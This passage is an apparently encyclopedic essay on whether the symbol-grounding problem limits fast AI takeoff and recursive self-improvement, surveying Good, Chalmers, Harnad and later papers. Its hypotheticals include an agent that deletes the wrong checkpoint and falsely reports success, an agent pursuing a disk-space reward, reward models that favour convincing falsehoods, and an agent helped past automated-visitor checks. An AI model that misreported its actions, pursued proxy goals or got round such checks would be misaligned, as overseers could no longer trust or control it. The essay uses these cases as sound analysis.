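# Does unresolved grounding limit fast takeoff and recursive self-improvement?

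## What takeoff and grounding mean

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Many arguments for a fast takeoff rely on recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI improves the process that produces the next. Grounding is the connection between a system's words or internal states and the things in the world they are about. Most writers on takeoff are statisticians, economists or forecasters, most writers on grounding are philosophers or cognitive scientists, and few works discuss the two together.

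Grounding problems could affect takeoff through mistakes in ordinary work. For example, an engineer at an AI company might tell an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by issuing commands) to delete an old checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model, and the agent might delete the current one instead. Such mistakes may make a loop of AI systems building AI systems run more slowly than people who predict a fast takeoff expect if they are common and hard to catch, but they may hardly matter if they are rare or easy to notice and undo.

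As of December 2026, AI does a growing share of AI research. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, under human supervision. AI's work on physical things lags behind.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the takeoff argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The argument has four steps.

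1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. A better machine is also a better designer, so the step repeats, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

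The repetition in step 4 is mostly implicit in Good's text. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes it as a chain in which a first AI creates a second, which creates a third, each more capable than its parent at intellectual work, including AI research. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, expresses the chain as premises about three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each holds only "absent defeaters", meaning anything that keeps a system from using a capacity it has, such as a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. A machine that keeps deleting the wrong files is probably not an example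 of a defeater, because it lacks part of the capacity itself. Anyone who raises grounding as an objection therefore has to deny one of the premises.

"Unquestionably" was too strong in any case. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues use economic models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) to show that an explosion need not follow even when AI can do all the research. Progress can slow if each discovery makes the next one harder to find, or if an input such as computing power runs short. They estimate that the feedback from AI into AI research is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

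### What counts as self-improvement, and how fast is fast

The "self" in recursive self-improvement means only that the process feeds back into itself, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). No single program has to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computer clusters together, as long as the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

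People disagree about how much of the work AI must do before it counts as recursive self-improvement. Fortune reported that some leading companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others count only AI that works towards that goal fully autonomously. Ord uses the term very broadly, covering everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and even gains that soon fizzle out. The broad use is convenient here because an agent can act on the wrong object at any degree of automation. But it also makes it easy to mistake evidence that AI helps researchers for evidence that the loop can run without them.

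Some of what people call self-improvement falls outside even the broad use. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes bounded self-refinement from open-ended self-improvement. When a model finds a better training method, the gains can compound because the method changes how the next model is produced, whereas redrafting its own essay improves only that essay.

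Nothing in Good's four steps fixes a speed. "Fast" here means that takeoff takes months or a few years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary, used the word more narrowly: as the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6* sets out the scheme, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The same summary gives Bostrom's formula for the pace:

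rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how little the system improves in response to that effort. An agent that works hard on the wrong file nominally adds optimisation power but doesn't improve the system.

A separate argument explains why takeoff might be fast. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years and that human-level AI takes over their design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so there would be no limit to the number of doublings in that time. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and notes that it is logically independent of the intelligence explosion, since machines could get faster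 without getting smarter, and vice versa. Physical limits would eventually stop the doublings. The arithmetic shows the importance of generation time, the time that one trip around the loop takes. The total is finite only because each trip is shorter than the last. If every trip included a step that always takes a month, such as a laboratory test that nobody can hurry, the total would grow without limit.

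Much of the recent debate concerns a software intelligence explosion, because new chips come from factories, which are slow to build. In such an explosion, better algorithms and data methods make AI progress accelerate while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed. Ord describes how economists model one version of it. If *C* is the amount of computing power and *A* is the efficiency with which AI uses it, the amount of AI labour is *L* = *C* × *A*. If *C* stays fixed and *A* doubles, the same chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers, who can then look for the next gain in *A*. This loop stays almost wholly inside computers and works on files, programs and test scores. Grounding errors can still occur there, as the checkpoint shows, but their consequences are different.

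### The symbol grounding problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad wrote the best-known statement of the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He aimed it at symbolic AI, in which programs handle symbols using rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. People can read meaning into such a program's output, but Harnad asked how the meaning could belong to the program itself instead of depending on its readers.

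Harnad's example is a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone who knows no Chinese can look up a word, then look up the characters in its definition, and keep going without ever reaching an actual horse or house. He thought learning Chinese this way would be difficult for an adult who already has a first language, though code-breakers do something similar by using the language they know and their knowledge of the world. He thought it would be impossible for a learner with no language at all, and a purely symbolic program is much closer to that learner.

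Harnad proposed tying basic words to the senses. A system that has learned from experience to recognise horses and stripes can learn that "zebra" means "horse with stripes" and then recognise a zebra on first sight. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that this only ties one kind of inner representation to another, without explaining what ties the sensory representations to actual horses. They also argue that the same problem arises for large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which compute with vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of symbols. The next section discusses whether those models overcome it.

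Part of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "grounding". Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses of it, all of which could apply to the checkpoint case.

| Sense of grounding | Example from Coelho Mollo and Millière | In the checkpoint case |
|---|---|---|
| Referential: a representation hooks onto a thing in the world | The word "Paris" refers to the city | The file path in the agent's command leads to one stored file |
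| Sensorimotor: a concept links to perception and movement | "Football" links to kicking and to the sight of a pitch | "Checkpoint" links to the look of an icon on a screenshot |
| Relational: a word gets meaning from other words | "Bachelor" gets meaning from "unmarried" and "male" | "Old" contrasts with "current" |
| Communicative: speakers settle on a shared meaning | A listener asks for an unclear remark again | The agent asks the engineer which file she means |
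| Epistemic: an expression links to stored information | MYCIN, a program for diagnosing blood infections, consults its medical rules | The agent consults the company's register of checkpoints |

Coelho Mollo and Millière treat referential grounding as the central sense because only it connects a representation with the thing it is about. The checkpoint case supports their view. An agent can know that "old" is the opposite of "current", consult the register and recognise the icon, and still delete the wrong file if the register is out of date. The other senses matter here mainly because they help the agent get the reference right.

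### Grounding errors, bad goals and slow work

A grounding error occurs when a system acts on, or reports about, something other than the thing intended. For example, suppose an agent is asked to delete an old checkpoint and picks the one with the earliest date. That morning, a colleague had copied the old checkpoint to a new disk, which gave it a newer date, so the agent deletes the current checkpoint instead. The command runs normally, and the agent falsely reports that it has deleted the old checkpoint.

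An agent can also fail without making a grounding error. If it correctly identifies the current checkpoint but deletes it anyway, because its training rewarded freeing as much disk space as possible, it has a bad goal. If it deletes the old checkpoint, as the engineer asked, before anyone has tested the new one, it has identified the right file but followed a bad plan. If it picks the right file but waits six hours for a manager's approval, the only problem is the delay. These problems need different fixes. A better register of files would prevent the grounding error but wouldn't stop an agent trained to free disk space. A faster approval system would help only the agent that has to wait, and would let the mistaken deletion happen sooner.

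The boundary is not always sharp. If "the old checkpoint" means last week's to the engineer and last year's to her colleague, part of the fault lies in the instruction. In a loop with little human direction, there may be no engineer, and "the thing intended" has to mean what the agent's own plan calls for.

Good gave this problem a mathematical form in the paper that introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion. He wrote P(O<sub>j</sub> | W<sub>i</sub>) for the probability that a speaker intends object O<sub>j</sub> when using the word W<sub>i</sub>. For the agent, W is "the old checkpoint" and the candidates for O are the files on the disk. Good thought an artificial neural network could learn meanings through reward and correction, much as a child does, if it was well enough connected to its inputs and outputs, so designers would not have to solve every problem of meaning in advance.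 He added that the machine would be easier to teach if it were partly a robot, since what a robot does is concrete. He also guessed that a baby's early familiarity with objects is more remarkable than anything in its later intellectual development, so most of the struggle would be to build a machine with the intelligence of an ape. AI has since developed in nearly the opposite order. It is much better at language and writing research code than at handling objects.

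### Three questions in one

To ask whether unresolved grounding limits a fast takeoff is to ask three things at once:

- Do the system's states refer to anything?
- Does the system pick out the right thing reliably?
- Does the world correct the system when it is wrong?

Harnad's problem concerns reference, and some still defend it as a limit on machines. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) lists symbol grounding among the constraints on general intelligence and holds that a system with only statistical links among its representations does not represent what its symbols mean. This bears on takeoff less directly than it seems to. Chalmers sets aside similar doubts about whether machines understand by measuring intelligence wholly through behaviour, since systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whatever went on inside them. Reliability can't be set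 aside in the same way, because deleting the wrong file is behaviour. Nor does precise reference ensure reliability, since the path in the agent's command refers precisely to the current checkpoint, which is the wrong file to delete.

Small error rates compound over many steps. Suppose an agent picks the right object 99 times in 100, and one cycle of research needs 100 such choices. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, only about 37% of cycles will be free of error (0.99 to the power of 100). This example is hypothetical, but it shows why a high success rate on single steps does not guarantee reliability over a whole cycle. The result depends heavily on the assumption that nothing corrects the errors.

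Outside correction is information that can prove a model wrong and that the model did not produce, such as a measurement, a proof checker's verdict or a customer's choice. For example, if a training run starts from an old checkpoint by mistake, its test scores should be lower than expected, which gives a person or a program a reason to look for the error. An agent that checks only its own report of what it deleted has no outside correction and will find no errors. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* finds that training a model on its own output works where a program can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where it cannot. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compares a fully closed loop, which takes in nothing from outside, to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks down into noise. It is debatable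 how closed the loops at AI companies are, and so how well the comparison fits them.

Correcting errors also takes time. A failed test can expose a missing file within minutes, whereas a mislabelled cell culture may go unnoticed until an experiment ends weeks later. Such delays are a lasting bottleneck if they keep progress from accelerating however capable the system becomes. They are a transient limit, which only postpones a takeoff, if better simulations, more parallel experiments or more careful agents can shorten or eliminate them.

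## Whether takeoff arguments assume that AI picks out the right objects

The best-known takeoff arguments don't explain how a machine would identify the things it works on. Good wrote about meaning elsewhere in his paper, but his four steps go straight from designing machines to designing better ones. Critics can overlook the question too. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives five reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion, all of which concern growth. For example, good ideas get harder to find, and a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process.

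If takeoff arguments assume reliable identification, they do so silently, and finding the assumption means spelling out the argument. No single author gives it in exactly this form, but four premises cover most of what Good, Chalmers and later writers need:

1. AI can do the work of AI research.
2. Better AI does this research better, so each generation helps to make a better one.
3. The gains carry over from AI research to other fields.
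4. AI with these gains acts on the world, directly or through people who follow its designs.

If all four premises hold and the loop runs quickly enough, the result is a fast takeoff that changes the world outside computers. The argument for a software intelligence explosion requires only premises 1 and 2.

### What the system must identify at each premise

The objects in AI research are mostly files. To test whether a new data set makes a model better, an agent has to start from the right weights (the numbers that training adjusts), load the right data, run the experiment with the right settings and compare the right two benchmark scores. Computers make much of this easy, because a file path leads to one file and a program can quickly check whether two files are identical. The hard part is matching a description in an instruction or a plan, such as "the old checkpoint", to the right path.

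People also sometimes pick out the wrong object, and AI research has advanced anyway. The premise that AI can do the research therefore doesn't require perfect identification, only an error rate low enough for research to keep advancing. But errors that make results look good are harder to notice. Suppose an agent means to compare its new model with the company's best one but uses a weaker model's score by mistake. The new model then looks better than it is, and the agent has no reason to look for a fault, as it would after a disappointing score. The premise depends moderately on identifying objects correctly, and more on catching the errors that make results look good.

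The premise that better AI does research better depends most directly on AI picking out the right objects, because the system has to recognise an improvement. Chalmers defends a version of this premise, the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad objects that Chalmers relies on one comparison, between Alan Turing and an average person, and confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

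A similar confusion can occur inside the self-improvement loop. An agent choosing among candidate successors sees their benchmark scores, but it needs the candidate that will do the best AI research. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that the agent with the best results today may not produce the strongest successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that a change to one component need not improve a system's general research ability. If an agent reports a gain in research ability when only a test score has risen, it has arguably made a grounding error, because its report is about the score and not the ability it was meant to describe.

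Choosing the wrong successor matters more than spoiling one experiment, because later generations inherit the result. In a hypothetical loop, the right choice makes the system 10% better at research and the wrong choice makes it 20% worse. With no wrong choices, its ability doubles in a little over seven generations. If one choice in five is wrong, average growth falls to about 3% per generation and doubling takes about 22 generations. If three in ten are wrong, growth stops. The survey's remedies include testing on material the system has not seen, checking that older abilities still work, and rolling back to an earlier version when a change goes wrong, though rolling back helps only if the system can tell the versions apart.

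Chalmers's premise that gains carry over to other fields doesn't require a single quantity called general intelligence. The blog post *the singularity overview and framework* (2012) explains that machines only need some capacity that amplifies itself and correlates with other capacities of practical importance. The ability to pick out the right object may or may not be one of those other capacities. In mathematics, a definition settles which object a proof is about, so there is little risk of misidentifying it. In chemistry or medicine, the objects are samples, instruments and patients, which have nothing like a file path unless someone labels them, and labels can come off. Fields therefore differ in how much they depend on identification, and whether practice with files makes an agent any better at identifying laboratory samples is an empirical question.

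An AI that acts on the world must also identify machines, materials and people. A system that runs a chemical plant has to open the right valve, and if it opens the wrong one, it can't restore the plant from a backup. The premise depends most on correct identification when AI controls the machines itself, and less when people carry out its designs, because a technician can find the right valve from a drawing and may notice if the drawing shows the wrong one. However, the work then goes at the technician's pace.

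### What would make a model's words refer

Takeoff arguments therefore assume that AI identifies things reliably enough. This assumption is strongest when the AI chooses successors or controls machinery. Philosophers who write about grounding usually ask instead whether a system's words and inner states are about anything at all, apart from the meaning people read into them. If language models' words referred to nothing, a critic could say that the models' "AI research" has no subject matter and that the takeoff argument fails at premise 1.

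Harnad's standard would exclude models trained only on text, because they lack the two kinds of sensory representation he wanted symbols to rest on. Iconic representations reflect the shapes that objects project onto the senses. Categorical representations keep only the features that stay the same across a category, which lets a system tell horses from other animals.

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller support a related doubt with a story, which Coelho Mollo and Millière retell. Two castaways on neighbouring islands message each other through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a tree, and its messages seem to mean nothing, even if they look sensible to the castaways.

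Coelho Mollo and Millière answer with another thought experiment, in which brain implants record everything that millions of people perceive and do over their lifetimes, and a model learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. This model would link words very closely to sights, sounds and movements. But like a text-only model, it would only have processed records of other people's interactions with the world. So if text-only models lack contact with the world, linking words to sensory data is not enough to provide it.

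It is not enough either for a model's words to share the structure of the things they name. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which the language model GPT-3 received some colour names with their numerical codes and then produced good codes for colours missing from the examples. The model's colour words evidently relate to one another much as the colours do. But one can find some mapping between almost any two sets of things, so a mapping alone can't make one set about the other.

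On their account, grounding depends on both information and history. A state must carry information about a thing, as smoke does about fire, and the system must use the state because it carries that information. The state must also have a history of learning or selection that gives it the function of carrying that information, because otherwise it could never be wrong. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges because evolution selected them for doing so. If such a neuron fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene.

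Text-only models get their information about the world secondhand, which Coelho Mollo and Millière think is enough for grounding. Most people know of enriched uranium only through others, but they can still think about it. A model that learns from human writing gets its information in the same way, one step further removed.

The right history is harder to find. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its success depends only on the text. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also finds it difficult to locate a function in pre-training that involves the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière look instead to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three stages:

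1. People rank a model's answers to the same prompt, partly for truthfulness.
2. A separate reward model learns to predict these rankings.
3. Further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

They argue that this gives the language model the function of stating facts correctly, so it misrepresents the world when it gets them wrong. Examples in a prompt can have a similar effect while the model is processing that prompt.

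This argument has a weakness that matters for takeoff, although Coelho Mollo and Millière don't discuss takeoff. The reward model predicts what people will prefer, so a false answer that convinces the raters gets as much reward as a true one. The difference between preferred and true answers may be small where the raters know the subject, but it would grow in research where no rater knows the answer. Training that uses measurements or a proof checker would not depend on the raters' knowledge in this way.

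Even if the argument succeeds, it does little to support the four premises. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that accuracy is irrelevant to whether a state represents something. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm is much less harmful than a missed predator, but their alarms are still about predators. Similarly, an agent can represent a checkpoint and still delete the wrong one.

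### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. The models rely on text that people have already grounded by perceiving things, acting on them and answering to one another for what they say.

The argument compares two routes from a question to claims about the world. On the human route, a person in situation *h* consults reliable writing and interprets it, which gives a set of propositions P<sub>human</sub>(*h*). On the AI route, the person writes a prompt, the model produces an output, and the person interprets the output, which gives the set P<sub>AI</sub>(*h*). The AI route is sound if

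P<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) ⊆ P<sub>human</sub>(*h*)

The model may add only what an ideally well-informed person could have drawn from reliable writing. Anything else counts as a hallucination. People also have a direct link to the world through experience, which the AI's route to the world never includes.

Floridi and colleagues hold that if several situations can lead to the same prompt, a safe answer contains only what is true in all of them. If an agent is told to delete "the old checkpoint", which could mean last week's file or last year's, no claim about which file to delete is true in both cases, so a careful agent would ask before deleting anything.

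Floridi and colleagues reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière that even if some states inside a model track things in the world, the tracking is parasitic on the people who wrote the training text. They also criticise a different theory, on which a model's words have meaning because human feedback trains it to follow the norms of a language. They object that a reward changes the model's weights without giving the model a reason that it could understand, accept or reject. But evolution didn't give the neurons in the visual cortex reasons either, and Coelho Mollo and Millière's account doesn't require them, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

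Floridi and colleagues extend their verdict to cameras, robots and software tools. They argue that an image file is another representation, and that the output of a search or a program is more content for the model to process. This is less convincing when an agent is carrying out a task. They define content as something that people wrote, but nobody wrote the amount of free space that a disk reports after a deletion, which depends on what the disk holds at that moment. If the agent deletes a file of the wrong size, the reading will differ from the expected one and can expose the mistake. A description of the disk from last month can't do this because it stays the same whatever the agent deletes, even though both may reach the model as text.

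In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) count tools and feedback as sources of grounding. They define intelligence as having four capacities: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and the ability to learn from experience. They argue that prediction needs no grounding, because language models predict text very well from statistics alone. In their view, the other three need an outside standard of good and bad results and an environment that responds consistently to the agent's actions, but the environment can be digital. They imagine an agent that tries to earn money online by selling code fixes and small programs. It works out which jobs pay best and does more of them. A cooperative human transfers money for it and gets it past checks that block automated visitors.

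This account suits takeoff arguments best, since files, tests and training runs make up the kind of environment it describes. But it shows less than it may seem to, because its conclusion depends on the choice of four capacities and its example assumes an agent that already works as well as possible. Ma and Narayanan also concede that AI will probably arise first in embodied form, because a sufficiently rich and consistent digital world is hard to build.

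In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) argues that language models refer to things in a partial, derivative way, through language and without the perception and memory that support human reference. On this account, people refer to Paris through a profile, which includes ways of describing the city, distinguishing it from Paris, Texas, drawing conclusions about it and correcting mistakes. Human writing contains traces of these practices, and training turns the traces into numerical patterns that the right context can activate.

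Rhee's evidence includes work by Anthropic researchers, who found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that they associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model's answers turned towards the bridge in many contexts. The feature therefore influenced the model's answers and was more than a label the researchers had given it. But people have written a great deal about the bridge, and the experiment doesn't show how well such features form for things that hardly anyone has described.

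Rhee also attributes many false answers to activating the wrong profile, as when a question about Paris, Texas, brings up facts about the French capital. An agent that confuses two checkpoints makes a similar mistake. Of these accounts, Rhee's comes closest to explaining grounding errors as well as reference, although it covers what models write and not what agents do.

### Whether reliable behaviour is enough

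These theories disagree about whether an agent refers to the file it deletes, but they can all agree on which file it deleted. A defender of takeoff can reply that only the deletion matters. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the more general question of whether language models could succeed just as well without referential grounding, if grounding is only supposed to explain their success. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version of the octopus story, the castaways may never notice that an octopus has taken the place of one of them in their conversation. If AI systems could replace a company's researchers that successfully, its research would go as fast as research by people who mean what they say.

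The reply works against any theory that lets two systems behave identically when only one of them refers. It fails against a theory that predicts different behaviour, and some critics predict this. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult, because it knows nothing about coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière respond that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. Those answers are evidence against the prediction, but they may not describe a catapult that works, and a takeoff would need working designs.

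Floridi and colleagues predict that models will always hallucinate, because a model without grounding can't distinguish a true claim from one that is merely likely to appear in text. Even if they are right, the effect on takeoff depends mostly on how often this happens. A research loop could tolerate one undetected error in a million choices far more easily than one in ten. Their philosophical argument gives no rate, so the rate would have to be measured.

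In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) told 13 language models about an imaginary object called a "kluben", which is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. The models had to invent a story around it, say what inner traits it would have if it had emotions, and explain how its warmth relates to its absorption of light. Each model answered five times, and Oka scored the answers out of 60 on criteria that included accuracy of understanding, coherence, creativity and style. Several commercial models consistently did well, which shows that models can write coherently about a new concept. Finding the right object among several similar ones is a different skill, and the test couldn't measure it because no kluben exists.

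### Objects that nobody has described

Critics can accept that behaviour is what counts and still expect it to get worse as a takeoff proceeds. Floridi and colleagues think that models do well on subjects where human writing is accurate, consistent and widespread, and gradually worse where it is less so. Rhee holds that a single mention is not enough for a stable profile, and that even the fact that Paris is the capital of France has to recur in many different contexts during training. Neither work applies these points to takeoff, but a critic could. A takeoff would lead to model designs that no person has studied and materials that no person has handled. If AI identifies things by borrowing human descriptions, it may run out of them just when it would have to keep improving for the takeoff to continue.

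This is probably a small problem for things that the AI or its tools create. A new training run gets an identifier when it starts, just as a newborn whom nobody has written about before gets a hospital wristband. A log records the run's settings, and an agent can read the log. Rhee's point about repetition is about what training stores in the weights, but a log entry can go straight into the prompt.

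The worry is stronger where nobody has settled what counts as one thing. Suppose several training runs fail in the same week, and an agent gives all the failures one name although they have two different causes. The agent has no list of correct groupings to check, and later reports that use the name will repeat the mistake. Human scientists face this problem too, and can solve it by finding an experiment in which the two kinds of failure behave differently. An AI that can run such experiments could do the same.

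The theories of reference differ on whether an AI's experiments could ground new words without human help. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account seems to allow it. A chain of testimony about uranium must start with someone or something that had contact with uranium, but neither of their conditions requires this to be a human. Ma and Narayanan would presumably agree, since they require consistent feedback. Floridi and colleagues would treat the AI's measurements as more content and deny that they ground anything.

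But their formal test can't show that the AI would actually go wrong. It compares the AI's claims with what a person could draw from reliable writing, so a true discovery counts as a hallucination if no existing writing supports it. Floridi and colleagues accept this kind of result for a customer-service chatbot at the payments company Klarna. When it correctly answers a question about writing Python code, they class the answer as a failure because the company's service material doesn't support it. They also acknowledge that a hallucination in their sense can be true by another standard. An AI that went beyond human knowledge would produce many such "hallucinations", and the test would not separate its discoveries from its mistakes.

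Where human descriptions run out, an AI with borrowed grounding needs measurements or experiments of its own to find out what it is dealing with. The takeoff argument therefore depends on how quickly the AI can get them. If it can get them only slowly, takeoff will slow down there even if the AI's reasoning is excellent.

### The system itself as an object to identify

A self-improving system may also need to identify itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that lasting self-improvement requires a system to have a sufficiently complete description of whatever it is improving. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's work on self-replicating machines. Von Neumann noticed that machines usually make things simpler than themselves, whereas living things can have offspring at least as complex as themselves. He concluded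 that below a critical level of "complication", each generation is simpler than the last.

Von Neumann's self-copying machine has a controller, a part that builds from blueprints and a part that copies them. Its own blueprint describes all three. The machine makes two copies of this blueprint, builds a new machine from one and attaches the other to the new machine, which can then repeat the process.

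Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for AI, which a system crosses when it becomes capable of introspection. By this they mean that it can simulate its own operation, and they make no claim about consciousness. Their model program treats its own source code in three stages. It simulates the code for at most *T* steps (f<sub>T</sub>), evaluates the result (*V*) and modifies the code in response (*M*). A standard result in the theory of computation, Kleene's second recursion theorem, guarantees that there is a program *ω* for which

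φ<sub>ω</sub> ≃ φ<sub>M(V(f<sub>T</sub>(ω)))</sub>

Here φ<sub>ω</sub> is the function that *ω* computes, and ≃ means that both sides give the same outputs for the same inputs. So running *ω* has the same effect as running the modified code that the three stages produce from *ω* itself. *ω* doesn't need to be given its own code, because it can reconstruct the code from a description it contains.

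Current models don't appear to meet this standard. Zhang and colleagues review experiments on self-knowledge and find mixed results. In one, models predicted their own settings, such as how random their output is, no more accurately than they predicted another model's. In another, a model predicted its own behaviour better than an outside model could. A model's weights are also far too large to fit in its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. If the threshold is real, an AI system that fails to represent itself might be unable to sustain the loop in premise 2.

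There are good reasons to doubt that the threshold would delay a takeoff. Zhang and colleagues call it a conjecture, have no single measure of how close a system is to it, and leave open whether it is sharp or gradual. Their theorems concern an idealised program, and they describe the application to current language models as conditional and empirically unresolved. They prove that the program can eventually turn itself into any other program, but the proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change and a procedure that tries possible texts one after another. The proof shows that the program can reach a better version of itself, but not how it would recognise that version or how long the search would take.

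Under another theorem, a system that can make any change it chooses to its own code must contain a complete description of itself, provided it gets none of that code from outside. Zhang and colleagues accept that a system given its own code doesn't need this special structure, but they say that its self-modification is then not autonomous. At an AI company, the code and weights are in files that an agent can copy if it has permission. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a looser idea of autonomy, in which AI does much of the work with limited human direction and may still depend on human infrastructure. This looser idea fits takeoff better, because relying on a file server doesn't obviously slow recursive self-improvement.

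An AI can also contribute to the self-improvement loop by helping to train a separate successor. People built today's models without a complete description of their own brains, and it isn't clear why an AI would need more self-knowledge than that to build the next model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* describes systems that already improve parts of themselves by simpler means. STOP rewrites the program around a language model and leaves the model unchanged. The Darwin Gödel Machine tries out changes to its own code, tests the results and keeps an archive of versions. Zhang and colleagues object that the Darwin Gödel Machine still relies on outside benchmarks and on criteria that people designed. This reliance is a more serious limit than the lack of a complete self-description, because it affects whether the system can tell that a change has made it better.

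The introspection argument leaves open the more ordinary problem of keeping track of versions. A company may run many copies of several versions of a system at once. If an agent tests version 7 and reports the result as version 8's, it has made a grounding error about versions of its own system. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can show which version the agent tested, but not whether the test measured the ability to do research.

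## How much correction from outside a self-improving system needs

A company can keep perfect records of its AI versions without knowing which one does the best research. Finding out requires outside correction, which usually takes time, so how much correction a self-improvement loop needs affects how fast it can run. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives a simple mathematical model of such a loop, in which an AI system trains its successor partly on its own output and partly on outside data.

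### Training a model on its own output

A language model gives a probability to every possible text. Call these probabilities *Q*. Suppose the model writes a huge amount of text, and a successor with probabilities *R* learns to predict it. For each text, training penalises the successor by −log *R*, which is large if the successor thought the text unlikely. The average penalty is

H(*Q*) + D<sub>KL</sub>(*Q* ‖ *R*)

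The entropy H(*Q*) measures how unpredictable the old model's text is, and the successor can't change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D<sub>KL</sub> measures how far *R* is from *Q*. It is never negative and is zero only when *R* equals *Q*, so the successor does best by copying the old model exactly, including its mistakes.

Suppose researchers ask a model which of two training methods is better, and it answers "A" 70% of the time, although B is better. A successor that learns only from these answers gets its lowest average penalty, 0.88 bits per answer, by also answering "A" 70% of the time. If it answered "B" 70% of the time, it would be right more often, but its penalty would rise to 1.37 bits. More computing power would only bring it closer to the old model's 70%.

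Real training uses a limited number of examples, which can make the copy worse than the original. Researchers call the decline over generations model collapse. In the simplest case, each generation draws *N* answers from the previous one and uses their frequencies as its own probabilities. A rare answer that isn't drawn gets a probability of zero and can't return. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, and show that on average it falls by a fraction 1/*N* per generation. With 1,000 answers per generation, about 37% of the diversity is left after 1,000 generations.

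This calculation covers only pure copying, not the training of neural networks in general. According to Zenil and colleagues' summary of the research, collapse can occur when each generation's output replaces the earlier data, and keeping the earlier data can prevent it.

### Mixing in data from outside

Now let some of the training data come from outside. Let *P* be the probabilities in the outside data, which stay the same throughout, and let *a*<sub>t</sub> be the share of round *t* that comes from outside. The next model is then a weighted average:

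*Q*<sub>t+1</sub> = *a*<sub>t</sub>*P* + (1 − *a*<sub>t</sub>)*Q*<sub>t</sub>

Subtracting *P* from both sides shows that each round multiplies the remaining error by (1 − *a*<sub>t</sub>). After *t* rounds,

*Q*<sub>t</sub> − *P* = (1 − *a*<sub>0</sub>)(1 − *a*<sub>1</sub>) … (1 − *a*<sub>t−1</sub>) × (*Q*<sub>0</sub> − *P*)

The product of the factors is the fraction of the initial error that remains. If any round uses only outside data, the error disappears in that round. Otherwise, the product shrinks to zero exactly when the shares *a*<sub>0</sub> + *a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> + … add up to infinity.

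The shares can add up to infinity even if they shrink towards zero. Take *a*<sub>t</sub> = 1/(*t* + 2), so that the outside shares are ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The factors are ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on, and nearly everything cancels when they are multiplied:

½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × *t*/(*t* + 1) = 1/(*t* + 1)

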